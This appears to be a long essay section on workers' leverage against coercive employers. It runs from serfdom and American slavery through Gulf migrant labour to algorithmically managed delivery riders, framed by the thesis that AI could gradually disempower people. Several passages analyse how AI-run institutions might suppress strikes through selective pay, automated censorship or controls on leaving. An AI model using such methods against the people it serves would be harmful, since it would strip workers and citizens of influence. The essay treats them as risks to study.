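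Scarcity affects this calculation in two ways. With fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, so V goes up and the landlord wants more effort and uses more force. But other employers are short of workers too and offer more, so U also goes up. In the model, a higher U reduces the use of force, even though the landlord has a bigger wage to avoid paying. A worker with good alternatives is expensive to keep, so the landlord settles for less effort, which leaves fewer good harvests on which force would save money.

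Coercion therefore increases if scarcity raises V by more than U, and decreases if it raises U by more. For a numerical example, suppose effort costs the worker −50 × ln(1 − e) and force costs the landlord F²/200. The next unit of force then costs F/100 and saves e, so the landlord stops at F = 100e. The landlord's most profitable level of effort satisfies

V − U = 50 × [1 − ln(1 − e) + e/(1 − e)] − 100e

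The values of V and U below are invented, and the other rows follow from them:

| | Before the shortage | Shortage, good alternatives | Shortage, few alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a good harvest (V) | 105 | 115 | 133 |
| What the worker could get elsewhere (U) | 20 | 46 | 22 |
| V − U | 85 | 69 | 111 |
| Chance of a good harvest (e) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Force (F) | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| What the worker ends up with (U − F) | −30 | 6 | −38 |

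Labour becomes scarcer in both of the last two columns. When workers have somewhere else to go, the landlord uses a fifth less force and the workers end up better off. The landlord uses a fifth more force when they have nowhere else to go, and they end up worse off even though their work has become more valuable. A negative result means a worker would rather have nothing, but trying to leave would be no better than staying.

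What a worker can get elsewhere, U, also depends on who the other employers are. If someone who escapes has an even chance of ending up with another coercive landlord, the model reduces U by the amount of force that landlords typically use. If the chance is four in five, it reduces U by four times that amount. Each landlord's violence thus makes it easier for the others to hold their workers, and a nearby town that offers jobs without coercion protects even peasants who never go there.

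Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that England was like the middle column and eastern Europe like the last one. In the east, western demand had raised the price of grain, and towns were few and mostly weak. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure either effect. The model also takes the cost of force as given, but much of the difference between the two regions was in whether governments would help landlords stop peasants from leaving.

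Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested which of the two effects was stronger within a single society, using records from 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. On the whole, coercion was greater where labour was scarcer relative to land, although the effect weakened as land became more abundant. Because all the villages had the same political system, differences between governments cannot explain the result. But the finding concerns how much landlords coerced existing serfs, so it cannot explain why some countries had serfdom and others did not.

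### The enslaved workforce of the Confederacy

Domar thought the American South fitted his argument almost too easily. The South had vast amounts of fertile land and a crop that sold all over the world, but few free people willing to grow it for somebody else. Planters instead used enslaved Africans and their descendants, who numbered almost four million by 1860. The labor of enslaved people was essential to the southern economy, which was why slave owners guarded them so closely and defended slavery so fiercely.

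When war began in 1861, the Confederacy needed enslaved workers even more. An Alabama newspaper calculated that the South could put 600,000 men in the field, about a tenth of its white population, because enslaved people would keep the farms going. Enslaved people also built fortifications and hauled supplies. If being essential were enough to give workers leverage, they would have had a lot of it.

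Owners mostly responded with tighter control. *Black Reconstruction in America* (W. E. B. Du Bois, 1935) describes how they watched enslaved people more closely and spread stories that northern soldiers would sell runaways in the West Indies. The Confederacy exempted owners of 20 or more enslaved people from military service, which kept some white men at home as guards and enraged poorer men who had to fight. Du Bois also thought that slavery grew somewhat less harsh on plantations where few white men remained, because the white people still there were afraid. Need and fear thus led owners to make some concessions, but these did not include permission to leave.

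### Du Bois's general strike

The Union army, which fought for the North, did not set out to free enslaved people, and some of its generals sent runaways back. In May 1861 three enslaved men who had been building Confederate defences reached Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, needed labourers and could see that returning the men would help the enemy. He declared them "contraband of war", enemy property that an army may seize, and put them to work. Within days people were arriving by the dozen, and by the end of July there were 900. In August Congress passed a law stripping owners of any claim to enslaved people they used to support the rebellion.

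After that, enslaved people came to the army from the surrounding plantations wherever it went, first in northern Virginia and on the islands off South Carolina, then around New Orleans and along the Mississippi. Du Bois called this a general strike, "a strike on a wide basis against the conditions of work". He estimated that about half a million people took part directly, some 200,000 as Union soldiers and perhaps 300,000 as labourers, servants, spies and other helpers. He argued that they decided the war by taking their labour from one side and giving it to the other.

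Later estimates are similar, although they count slightly different things. House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, reports that more than 474,000 African Americans, or 12 to 15 per cent of the enslaved population, spent part of the war in a Union refugee camp. The Civil War Monitor's *The Refugees* cites estimates that 500,000 enslaved people, or one in eight, fled. The great majority of enslaved people never reached Union lines during the war.

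"Strike" fits this only loosely, because strikers normally mean to go back to the same employer on better terms, and these people meant never to go back. But many did bargain once they had escaped. In January 1863 General Nathaniel Banks ordered freed people in Louisiana who had no means of support to work, and tried to send them back to the plantations under semi-military discipline. They resisted, and the plan failed. Banks then had Black investigators report on what the workers needed, and he improved their pay and conditions. Planters in the occupied areas also had to start paying wages, often to people they had owned.

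Historians have largely accepted the core of Du Bois's argument. Foner (2013) credits him with anticipating modern research by treating Black Americans as pivotal actors in the war who emancipated themselves. James Oakes, in *DuBois's "General Strike"*, agrees that the Union could not have won without the transfer of labour, but notes that it also won for other reasons. He adds that Du Bois overlooked widespread disruption on plantations the Union army never reached.

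Oakes is much more critical of Du Bois's account of the North, in which the government stumbled into emancipation because the refugees left it no choice. Antislavery politicians had predicted for decades that enslaved people would run to an invading army, and one wrote to President Abraham Lincoln barely two weeks after the war began that this was "inevitable". If Oakes is right, the refugees succeeded partly because many people in power in Washington already wanted slavery to end and were willing to take them in.

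### What the army changed

Enslaved workers were essential in both 1850 and 1861, but hardly any of them could leave. Flight became common where Union troops were close by. A woman picking cotton ten miles from the nearest Union soldier had a far better chance of escaping than one 200 miles away, although they did much the same work and the Confederacy needed it just as badly. In the model, the army raised U and also lowered F, because owners near the front could no longer rely on patrols and courts to bring people back.

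Being able to leave also made it much less important for workers to act together. Collective action would have been hard for enslaved people, since nine tenths of them could not read or write and most lived on isolated plantations. A family could slip away at night without its neighbours doing the same, and one army observer remarked that there was "no plan in this exodus". English labourers after the plague could likewise move to a farm that paid more without needing a union. In both cases, employers or slaveholders could not stop the damage by arresting a few leaders.

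Leaving the plantations gave people much less say over what came after slavery. Freed people wanted land, and in January 1865 General William Sherman set aside a strip of the southern coast for them. Around 40,000 settled there on plots of up to 40 acres. Later that year, President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to the former owners. Slavery had ended, but planters still owned most of the land, and most freed people had to work for landowners.

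### If an AI-run institution needs human workers

If an AI-run institution needed people for physical work, it would have a reason to pay and treat them well, but also a reason to stop them from leaving. Judging by the model, the outcome would depend heavily on whether people could make a living elsewhere. Many competing employers, or public support for people who quit, would help workers as towns helped English peasants. If a few AI-run institutions controlled most jobs and shared records of who had quit, workers who left one would have to apply to another much like it.

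AI could also make it cheaper to control workers, and in the model cheaper force leads to more force, harder work and worse lives for workers. Capable robots would remove both the motive for holding on to human workers and the workers' leverage.

The comparison is limited because landlords and planters could rely on laws that denied their workers basic rights, and on armed men to bring back anyone who ran away. An institution bound by present-day law could not openly do the same.

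## Migrant workers in the Gulf states

Landlords and planters used the law to stop workers from leaving. Employers in the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, or UAE) still have a weaker form of that power through immigration rules. Unlike serfs, migrant workers there apply for their jobs and earn wages, often several times what they could make at home. But they do nearly all the private-sector work in countries where they have no vote and little prospect of citizenship.

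### Who does the work

Qatar had 3.2 million residents at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Zawya, and Asia Sentinel's *Gulf War's Fury Spotlights Migrant Workers' Dilemma* puts the foreign share at 88 per cent. GLMM's *Qatar*, from a research programme on Gulf labour markets and migration, reproduces the government's 2024 survey of people who work or are looking for work:

| Sector | Qataris | Non-citizens | Non-citizen share |
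|---|---|---|---|
| Government departments | 88,722 | 77,291 | 47% |
| Government companies | 15,828 | 64,274 | 80% |
| Private firms | 10,223 | 1,765,650 | 99.4% |
| Private households | 0 | 169,205 | 100% |
| All sectors, including smaller ones | 127,477 | 2,113,029 | 94% |

The UAE does not publish its population by nationality. GLMM's *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations* starts from the last published estimate of the number of citizens, a projection for 2010 based on the 2005 census, then adds births and subtracts deaths. This gives 1.3 million Emiratis among 10.3 million residents in 2022, so about 87 per cent were foreigners. The population had grown to 11.3 million by 2024. Michigan Public's *Far from home, millions of migrant workers in the Gulf are trapped* (2026) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that foreigners make up over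 92 per cent of the UAE's workforce. The share is higher in private firms, where the labour ministry counted 171,000 Emiratis in 2025, according to People Matters. That is roughly 2 per cent of the 7.8 million private-sector workers in an official 2024 survey.

Many of these foreigners have desk jobs. The same survey, summarised in Rasheed's *UAE among world's lowest in unemployment as labour force hits record*, classes about a third of everyone employed in the UAE as managers, professionals or technicians. That is some three million people, more than twice the number of Emiratis of all ages. Foreigners therefore do most of the country's skilled cognitive work as well as its building and cleaning, and neither has brought them political rights.

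Citizens do not have much of a vote either. Qatar held its only election for a national legislature in 2021, and Qataris approved a return to appointed members in a 2024 referendum. In the UAE, voters chosen by the rulers elect half of an advisory council. Citizens mainly get generous public services and secure jobs in government, which employs about 70 per cent of economically active Qataris even without counting state companies.

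### How employers and governments keep control

Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a foreign worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. A worker who loses the job must usually find another sponsor within a limited time or go home. An employer can also report a worker as having "absconded", which can lead to arrest and deportation even if the worker left because of unpaid wages.

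Workers usually arrive in debt. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 38 Indian, Nepali and Bangladeshi workers in March, including a Nepali chef in Abu Dhabi who said people pay the equivalent of $2,000 to $2,700 for such jobs. A restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned $485 a month would need four to six months' full pay to cover that, before interest. Many workers borrow the money informally, so one who quits early may go home owing more than the family can repay.

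Some sponsors charge workers for a visa but provide no job. Workers call this a "free visa". One taxi driver in Kuwait paid his sponsor about $226 a month and had to find his own passengers. He still owed the fee when the war cut his income to a fifth of what it had been.

Migrant workers find it hard to act together, and strikers risk arrest and deportation. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International, describes trade unions as banned, closed to migrants or too restricted to have much effect. Informal groups of workers from the same country share information and hand out food, but few can bargain with an employer.

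A Gulf employer can often get workers to obey by threatening to deport them, which is the reverse of the planters' method of control. The threat works because the job pays much more than work at home and because workers would still owe their debt after being deported. It would be much less frightening to someone with savings and a decent job to return to.

### What the reforms changed

Qatar agreed to a reform programme with the ILO in 2017, after facing an ILO complaint about forced labour and heavy criticism over the stadiums it was building for the 2022 World Cup. By early 2020, most workers no longer needed their employer's permission to leave the country. Later that year Qatar let workers change jobs without their employer's consent, and in March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus allowances for food and housing where the employer did not provide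 them. The ILO credited the minimum wage with raising basic pay for about 280,000 people, and the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judges that the reforms strengthened migrants' rights.

The UAE adopted a labour law in 2021 that forbids employers to charge workers for recruitment or keep their passports, and makes it easier for workers to move to another firm when a contract ends.

Workers have found these rights hard to use. Some employers in Qatar demanded a resignation letter with the company's stamp from anyone changing jobs, which informally brought back the old consent rule. Others cancelled residence permits or filed false absconding reports. Recruiters operate largely in Nepal, India and Bangladesh, where Gulf inspectors cannot reach them, and the workers interviewed in 2026 still described large recruitment fees.

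The reforms also mostly gave rights to individuals. Qatar lets workers elect representatives to committees inside a company, but not form a migrants' union that could call a strike across several companies. A worker who can change employers has a better alternative to a bad job, much as English labourers did after the plague. The right to change jobs can raise wages without giving migrants any say over the law, and a government can take it away without asking them.

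### What strikers have won

Migrants sometimes strike. In July 2008 several thousand Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait stopped work, complaining that contractors paid them far less than promised. The government set a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month (about $150) for cleaners on state contracts. It also deported hundreds of strikers.

Thousands of workers at Arabtec, a large construction company in Dubai, went on strike in May 2013 for higher pay, including money for food. Police and labour officials went to the camps where the men lived, and the strike ended within days without an agreed raise. The authorities held some strikers for deportation. Arabtec announced a pay rise for its manual workers later that year, though it did not present this as a settlement.

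In August 2022, three months before the World Cup, at least 60 workers blocked a road outside the Doha offices of the Al Bandary International Group. Some had gone seven months without wages. Police detained protesters and Qatar deported some of them, but the labour ministry said it would pay what the company owed.

In all three disputes, somebody had the authority to pay, so the last of the five conditions of leverage held. Paying was also a much smaller concession than letting the workers organise. Migrants could win money, especially when a government cared about its reputation, but the people who took the risk might be deported before it arrived. Deportation also removed experienced organisers, so the next strikers had to start again.

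Three disputes cannot show how often strikes succeed. Governments and companies have good reason to keep small stoppages quiet, and employers may settle some before anyone outside the camp hears of them.

### When the war came

Iran responded to the US and Israeli attack of February 2026 by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states. Migrants delivered food and water, staffed hospitals and maintained power and water systems under bombardment. If they had left in large numbers, their departure would have shown how much the Gulf governments depended on them.

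*'No other option'* (2026), an AFP report in the Oman Observer, found in August that most foreigners had stayed. *The Gulf Is Losing Its Workforce* (2026), by Gaurav Kumar in the American commentary site *Foreign Policy In Focus*, seems to have overstated the departures when it warned in June that workers were leaving "in significant numbers". More than 60,000 residents left Dubai in March, a little over 1 per cent of the city's population, but by July the population was 4.73 million, above the pre-war level. Those figures include bankers as well as construction workers, and do not show how many of the people who left came back.

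Dhakal (2026) reports in *Nepali workers outflow to GCC drops by 47 per cent* that fewer new workers left for the Gulf than a year earlier. Departures fell by 78 per cent from the Philippines in March, by 47 per cent from Nepal in March and April, and by 15 per cent from Bangladesh. For some weeks, employers could not easily fly in replacements, so the migrants already there should have had more leverage than usual.

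Migrant workers were in a poor position to benefit from the shortage of new arrivals because employers were also cutting jobs. Hotels and restaurants lost their customers, and one chef in the UAE said his kitchen had gone from 25 or 30 staff to three or four. Employers put people on unpaid leave and told them to buy their own tickets home at wartime prices. Hospital staff and water-tanker drivers were still essential, but they had the same debts and visas as other migrant workers.

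Governments also tightened their control. Amnesty counted more than 1,000 people arrested by Gulf states for sharing material about the war or expressing views on it, and police in several countries searched phones at random. The restaurant worker in Kuwait heard of fines of up to 1,000 dinars, nearly seven months of his salary, for having footage of an attack. Bahrain's ban on public gatherings made it harder for volunteers to take food to workers who had lost their pay.

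Going home was often worse for workers than staying. A Filipina mall worker in Dubai told AFP that she earned ten times what she could in the Philippines. Nearly 5,000 Bangladeshis who returned faced debt and unemployment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2026). The workers' home governments had reasons not to press the Gulf states hard. The Navhind Times' *War puts foreign workers in Gulf at greater risk* puts money sent from the Gulf at nearly 10 per cent of Nepal's national income and 3 to 5 per cent of that of Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Middle East Eye quotes a complaint that the sending countries exerted little pressure to protect their citizens.

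Nagraj (2026) reports in *Hiring in the UAE rebounds in third quarter despite uncertainty* that hiring had recovered by the third quarter. Most of the growth was in professional fields such as finance and strategy, so the article offers little evidence about builders or cleaners. But the war had not caused the mass departure of workers that would have shown what happens when the Gulf cannot find people to do its physical work.

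### Oil money and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show what could happen when a government no longer depends on its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the concept of the rentier state in 1970 with Iran in mind, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it to the Arab world in the 1980s. Taxpayers can bargain with their government because they can hide income or work less. A government that sells oil to foreigners can avoid this bargaining and hand out jobs and subsidies.

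Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations: oil states taxed little and spent freely, they could afford more internal security, and their economies did not draw people into the kinds of industrial and service jobs that seemed to encourage demands for democracy elsewhere.

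Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A simplified equation shows their main objection:

D = a + b × R

Ross wanted to know how relying on oil affects how democratic a country is. Democracy also depends on lasting features of a country, such as its history and the strength of its institutions. Countries where these features hinder democracy may also tend to rely more on oil, perhaps because weak governments fail to develop any other industry. If so, comparing countries will make oil look harmful to democracy even if it has no effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, and compared their paths with those of similar countries without oil. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic, and in some tests it seemed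 to make them more democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy in the years that followed. This plausibly reconciles the findings, since the theory concerns money that reaches the government, not oil in the ground. It also leaves fewer years of evidence, much of it from the same group of countries. By the same reasoning, AI profits would free a state from depending on its taxpayers only if the state could collect those profits.

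Oil money alone does not explain who has political power in the Gulf. Kuwait depends on oil as much as its neighbours do, yet for decades it had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers, until the emir suspended it in 2024. The theory also concerns citizens, whereas migrants lack a vote because of nationality law. Dubai has very little oil left, but it depends on migrants as heavily as anywhere in the Gulf.

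### Could a whole population be held this way?

The Gulf states are good evidence that people can do a country's essential work for generations without gaining political power. Money attracts the workers, and their legal status keeps them from using that work to win rights from the state. An AI-run institution that controlled pay and permits could attract and control workers in the same way without any robots.

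AI-run institutions would have more difficulty than Gulf employers in replacing workers. A construction company in Doha can recruit in Nepal because Nepal is poor and has its own government, schools and families to raise the next group of workers. A single country under AI-run institutions could do the same for as long as it was richer than others. If such institutions ran most of the world, there would be no outside supply of labour. They also could not deport people already in their home country. Dismissed strikers would remain there, needing food and with time to organise.

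Gulf rulers also have the support of a citizen minority that benefits from the arrangement. Qataris get secure jobs and other people's labour, and might lose both if two million foreigners could vote. Under AI-run institutions, owners of AI companies or a favoured group of officials might provide similar support. If everyone lost influence together, nobody would have the same stake in keeping everyone else out. But a population that AI had made rich might still accept having no say, as migrants do partly because they earn more than they could elsewhere.

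The rules also rely on human police, who could refuse to enforce them. Gulf rulers have reduced this risk by recruiting some of their forces abroad. Bahrain has long hired police from Pakistan and other countries. In 2011 The New York Times reported that the UAE was paying for a battalion of foreign troops, many of them Colombians, whose possible tasks included putting down unrest in labour camps. These recruits have few ties to the people they police, and they depend on the same government for their visas. But rulers still have to find people willing to do this work, as they do with labourers.

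## Delivery riders managed by algorithm

Gulf governments use visa rules and police to keep migrant workers from organising. A delivery company has less power over its riders, but they work alone, take instructions from an app and may never meet other riders. They are a good test of whether workers directed by software can learn enough about a shared problem to act together, which is the fourth condition of leverage. Riders in several countries have acted together, although companies and governments can easily make this harder.

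### What the software decides

Algorithmic management means that software does much of a supervisor's job. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) lists the decisions such systems make or support, including whom to recruit, which jobs to offer, what to pay for each, when people work and whether to close someone's account. On a typical delivery app, software picks a rider for each order, suggests a route, and sets a fee and a deadline. The customer may then rate the rider, and the rating can affect which orders the rider gets next.

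Riders usually see only their own offers. They may not know how much a bad rating counts, or whether a quiet evening is due to few customers, too many riders or a penalty.

In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders met the shorter deadlines by speeding and running red lights, and the software treated their faster times as evidence that the deadlines were reasonable. Each rider hurried because late deliveries cost them money, but hurrying made the deadlines worse for everyone. A rider who could see only their own phone would have had trouble discovering this.

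Complaining can also seem risky. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had locked them out of their accounts at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. In a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings.

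However, software rarely manages riders alone. IT for Change's *China Research Report* (2020) calls the algorithm an "invisible boss", but found that the outside labour agencies supplying many Chinese riders and drivers affected their welfare just as much. Unlike the shop that Luna ran, delivery platforms also have many human managers who set the software's goals.

### Which Chinese couriers protested

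The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compared two kinds of delivery work in *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), using 68 in-depth interviews, her own observations and a collection of 87 strikes and protests. Couriers on what she calls service platforms worked for a local station with a human manager, while those on gig platforms signed up through an app, chose their own hours and had no manager.

The software annoyed couriers on both service and gig platforms. On service platforms, managers could deal with some complaints before they spread, and the couriers' contracts and organisation gave them less reason and less opportunity to protest. Gig couriers had no comparable manager to complain to, and the company could change their pay through the app. Although they were more scattered, they were more likely to consider the work exploitative and to organise against it, and they had online groups that no manager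 supervised.

Lei's collection includes only recorded protests, so it can't show how often either kind of courier protests. People who choose gig work may also differ from those who want a regular job. Still, in Lei's study, the workers with the least human supervision were readier to act together. The China scholar Mary Gallagher told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the study's most important contribution was to show that gig workers can build solidarity without ever meeting in person. *Dynamics of Platform Architecture and Labor Unrest* (Chan, 2025) used Lei's approach to study strikes by Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong in 2021 and 2022.

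An AI-run company might therefore try to keep its workforce quiet by keeping a few human managers, or by using software that collects complaints and fixes the ones that cost little to fix.

### The arrest of Chen Guojiang

Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing, ran WeChat groups that reached about 14,000 riders. He advised them on accidents and pay disputes, and posted videos about their working conditions. In February 2021 he publicised complaints that the delivery company Ele.me had promised a large Lunar New Year bonus and then set targets that riders could hardly meet. The company apologised. Police detained Chen on February 25, and the authorities accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence they often use against activists. They held him for most of a year before releasing him.

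In July 2021, while Chen was still in custody, Chinese regulators told delivery companies to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage and to relax delivery deadlines. Riders' conditions had drawn public outcry since the *Renwu* article, so Chen's campaign was at most one cause. As with Kuwait's striking cleaners in 2008, the workers gained something while the government punished people who had spoken up.

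Chinese couriers continued to strike after Chen's arrest. Riders for Meituan, Ele.me's main competitor, went on strike in the southern city of Shanwei in April 2023.

### A victory in Greece

In September 2021 the Greek delivery company Efood told 115 riders on short-term contracts that they would have to become freelancers to keep working. The message became public, and thousands of customers deleted the app or gave it one-star reviews. Riders stopped work and rode through Athens in a motorcade. Within about ten days, the company promised permanent contracts to all 2,016 riders who had fixed-term contracts.

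The riders had the support of customers, who could switch to another app in a minute. Efood's managers cared about the company's reputation and could concede. The company had also made organising easier by giving 115 people the same bad news at once. If the app had gradually offered each of them slightly worse jobs, they might have taken much longer to notice that they shared a problem.

Greek riders have remained organised. In October 2026, fourteen delivery workers' unions sent the labour ministry joint demands on how to implement the European directive, according to *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform work directive* (Simits, 2026).

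### How one person can stop a protest

Riders deciding whether to strike look at what others are doing, as soldiers do when deciding whether to refuse an order. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models such decisions by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

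Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 joins, which brings in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the threshold of the person at 1 were 2 instead, the person at 0 would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act.

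Newspapers would probably describe a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. A failed protest is therefore poor evidence that people are content.

Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

r(t) is the share of people taking part at time t, and F(r(t)) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r(t). If 60 per cent are taking part now, the share taking part at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. The process stops when the share taking part no longer changes. In the altered crowd, that happens with one person rioting. It would also be stable for all 100 to riot, because each would see 99 others rioting, which is enough to meet anyone's threshold. The crowd never reaches that point because nobody will join when only one person is rioting.

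Granovetter thought the model suited strikes, since being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. Riders who can lose their accounts overnight resemble the teachers without tenure.

Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes join a little too early or hold back a little too long. The chance that someone joins is

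1 ÷ (1 + e^(m × (T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the number out of 100 already taking part, and m determines how closely people stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, a person who is waiting for two others has a 45 per cent chance of joining when only one has acted. Two people in the altered crowd are waiting for exactly two, so the chance that at least one of them joins at that step is about 70 per cent.

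A little unpredictability makes it harder for one cautious person to stop a protest. It can also start a protest in a group with no natural leader, and both effects are stronger in larger groups. Granovetter's example is better read as a warning about how fragile a protest can be than as a reliable way to prevent one.

### Hiding strikers and paying people to wait

A crowd that is harder to disrupt shows what a company or government could do with more effort. Suppose ten people will act alone, and the other 90 each have a different threshold, from 1 to 90. The first ten bring in ten more, those 20 bring in another ten, and eventually all 100 join. Changing one person's threshold no longer stops the others from joining.

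But if censorship lets each person see only half of those taking part, the protest stops at 19 people. If everyone can see three quarters, it stops at 37. People who would have joined a large protest stay out because they think it is still small, even though the censor has not changed anyone's opinion or arrested anybody.

Arrests instead remove the people with the lowest thresholds. Without the ten who are willing to start, nobody else in this crowd acts. Arresting a well-known organiser may also frighten others into waiting longer.

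Personalised pay could stop the same protest without arrests or censorship. After the first ten people have acted, the next to join are the ten with thresholds from 1 to 10. A company could stop the protest there by offering those ten a bonus large enough to keep them waiting, without paying the other 80 anything. Delivery and ride-hailing apps can already offer people different amounts for similar work, which the law professor Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. Picking the right ten would be much harder because nobody can observe a threshold directly. But an app records who turns down badly paid jobs, who logged off during the last strike and who seems to need the money, and AI might be able to make a useful guess from this data.

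Software can also discourage strikes without trying to identify strikers. Deliveroo's system in Italy let riders with better records choose their shifts earlier. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna ruled against the system in 2020 because it penalised riders who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Riders who joined a strike could expect worse shifts afterwards, which would tend to raise everyone's threshold for joining one.

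### Which posts Chinese censors removed

Evidence from China suggests that its government cares more about whether people can act together than whether they complain. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) automatically downloaded social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then automatically rechecked the sites to see which posts had disappeared. The main data covered about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics over six months in 2011, and the researchers analysed a random sample of about 127,000 of them.

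Censors concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together outside the government's control, or might do so. During these events they removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticized it. Harsh criticism of the government or its leaders did not make them more likely to remove a post.

Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, reports that when a burst of posts concerned an event with potential for collective action, censors removed a share that was on average 27 percentage points higher than usual for that topic. The share was one point lower than usual for bursts about government policy and four points lower for bursts about other news.

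Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, object that many of the sampled posts were about policies on which the government had asked for public comment, where officials would tolerate more criticism than elsewhere. This weakens the claim that criticism is generally safe, but not the finding that censors target collective action. King, Pan and Roberts also found support for that finding in a randomised experiment in which they submitted their own posts to Chinese sites. This research predates the tighter political controls of recent years, so the government may now remove more criticism too.

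In 2011 people did most of this censorship by hand. Each website employed up to 1,000 censors, and users easily got around automatic blocks with puns and look-alike characters. Language models are much better at recognising such tricks. Because this is cognitive work, a government could, without robots, replace most of its censors, including any who might have let something through out of sympathy.

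### Jedlička's objection

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how much people will fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but neglect feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines two decades later.

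Jedlička expects AI to create a similar conflict between people whose living depends on it and people who have lost work or independence to it. The threatened workers now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops, possibly before it arrives.

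This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment thesis have also considered protest. Duvenaud, for example, predicts that governments will restrict it. Skilled professionals may organise well, but their strikes will do little damage if AI can already do their jobs.

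### Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026

Opposition so far ranges from lone protests to strikes. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful AI, but neither company stopped. Jedlička also cites a 2026 campaign to poison AI training data, in which people publish misleading text for the companies' programs to collect.

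Unions have won more. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023. American video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike in 2025 with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before digitally copying their voice or movements. Both groups struck while employers still needed them, as the American dockworkers did.

Local campaigns against data centres have had a more physical effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks them in the United States, counted $64 billion in projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. Many of those projects were only delayed, and a developer can often build somewhere else. Even so, the campaigners had this influence without having to do essential work. Their influence depended on councils, courts and regulators that would listen to them, and an AI-run government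 might not listen.

### Using software to organise

There is much less evidence of AI helping people to coordinate. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, joined an online consultation about the area's future. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and voted on each other's, and Google's AI tools helped to summarise the results. The results showed agreement on more than 2,000 ideas, which people might not have discovered through ordinary political argument. But local officials had invited the residents to take part, and no resident risked a job by doing so.

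Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe FairFare, a tool that collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 ride-hailing drivers. Organisers in Colorado used it to estimate how much of each fare the companies kept, and said it helped them win a state law requiring more disclosure. FairFare is fairly ordinary software, but it let drivers see a pattern that no single driver's records could show. AI could make such comparisons easier for people with no technical training.

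It could also help with thresholds. Suppose each person in Granovetter's altered crowd privately told a trusted program how many others would have to join before they did. The program could then tell them that all 100 were willing to act if everyone else did. Unions have long done something similar with strike ballots. But anyone who can read the pledges also learns who is most willing to strike, so organisers would need a program and a messaging system that their employer does not control.

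### What riders in Europe can see and contest

The European Union's directive requires companies to give riders a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and forbids companies from monitoring it. Companies also may not use automated systems to process private conversations, judge someone's emotional state or predict whether someone will join a union or strike. The company in the example therefore could not use personal data to find the ten people worth paying to wait.

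The directive also gives people several ways to find out about the software and challenge its decisions:

- By their first working day, they must learn which decisions the software makes or supports, what data it uses, and which factors matter most.
- Companies must warn them before making changes that affect working conditions, and must consult employees' representatives on major changes to the software.
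- Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
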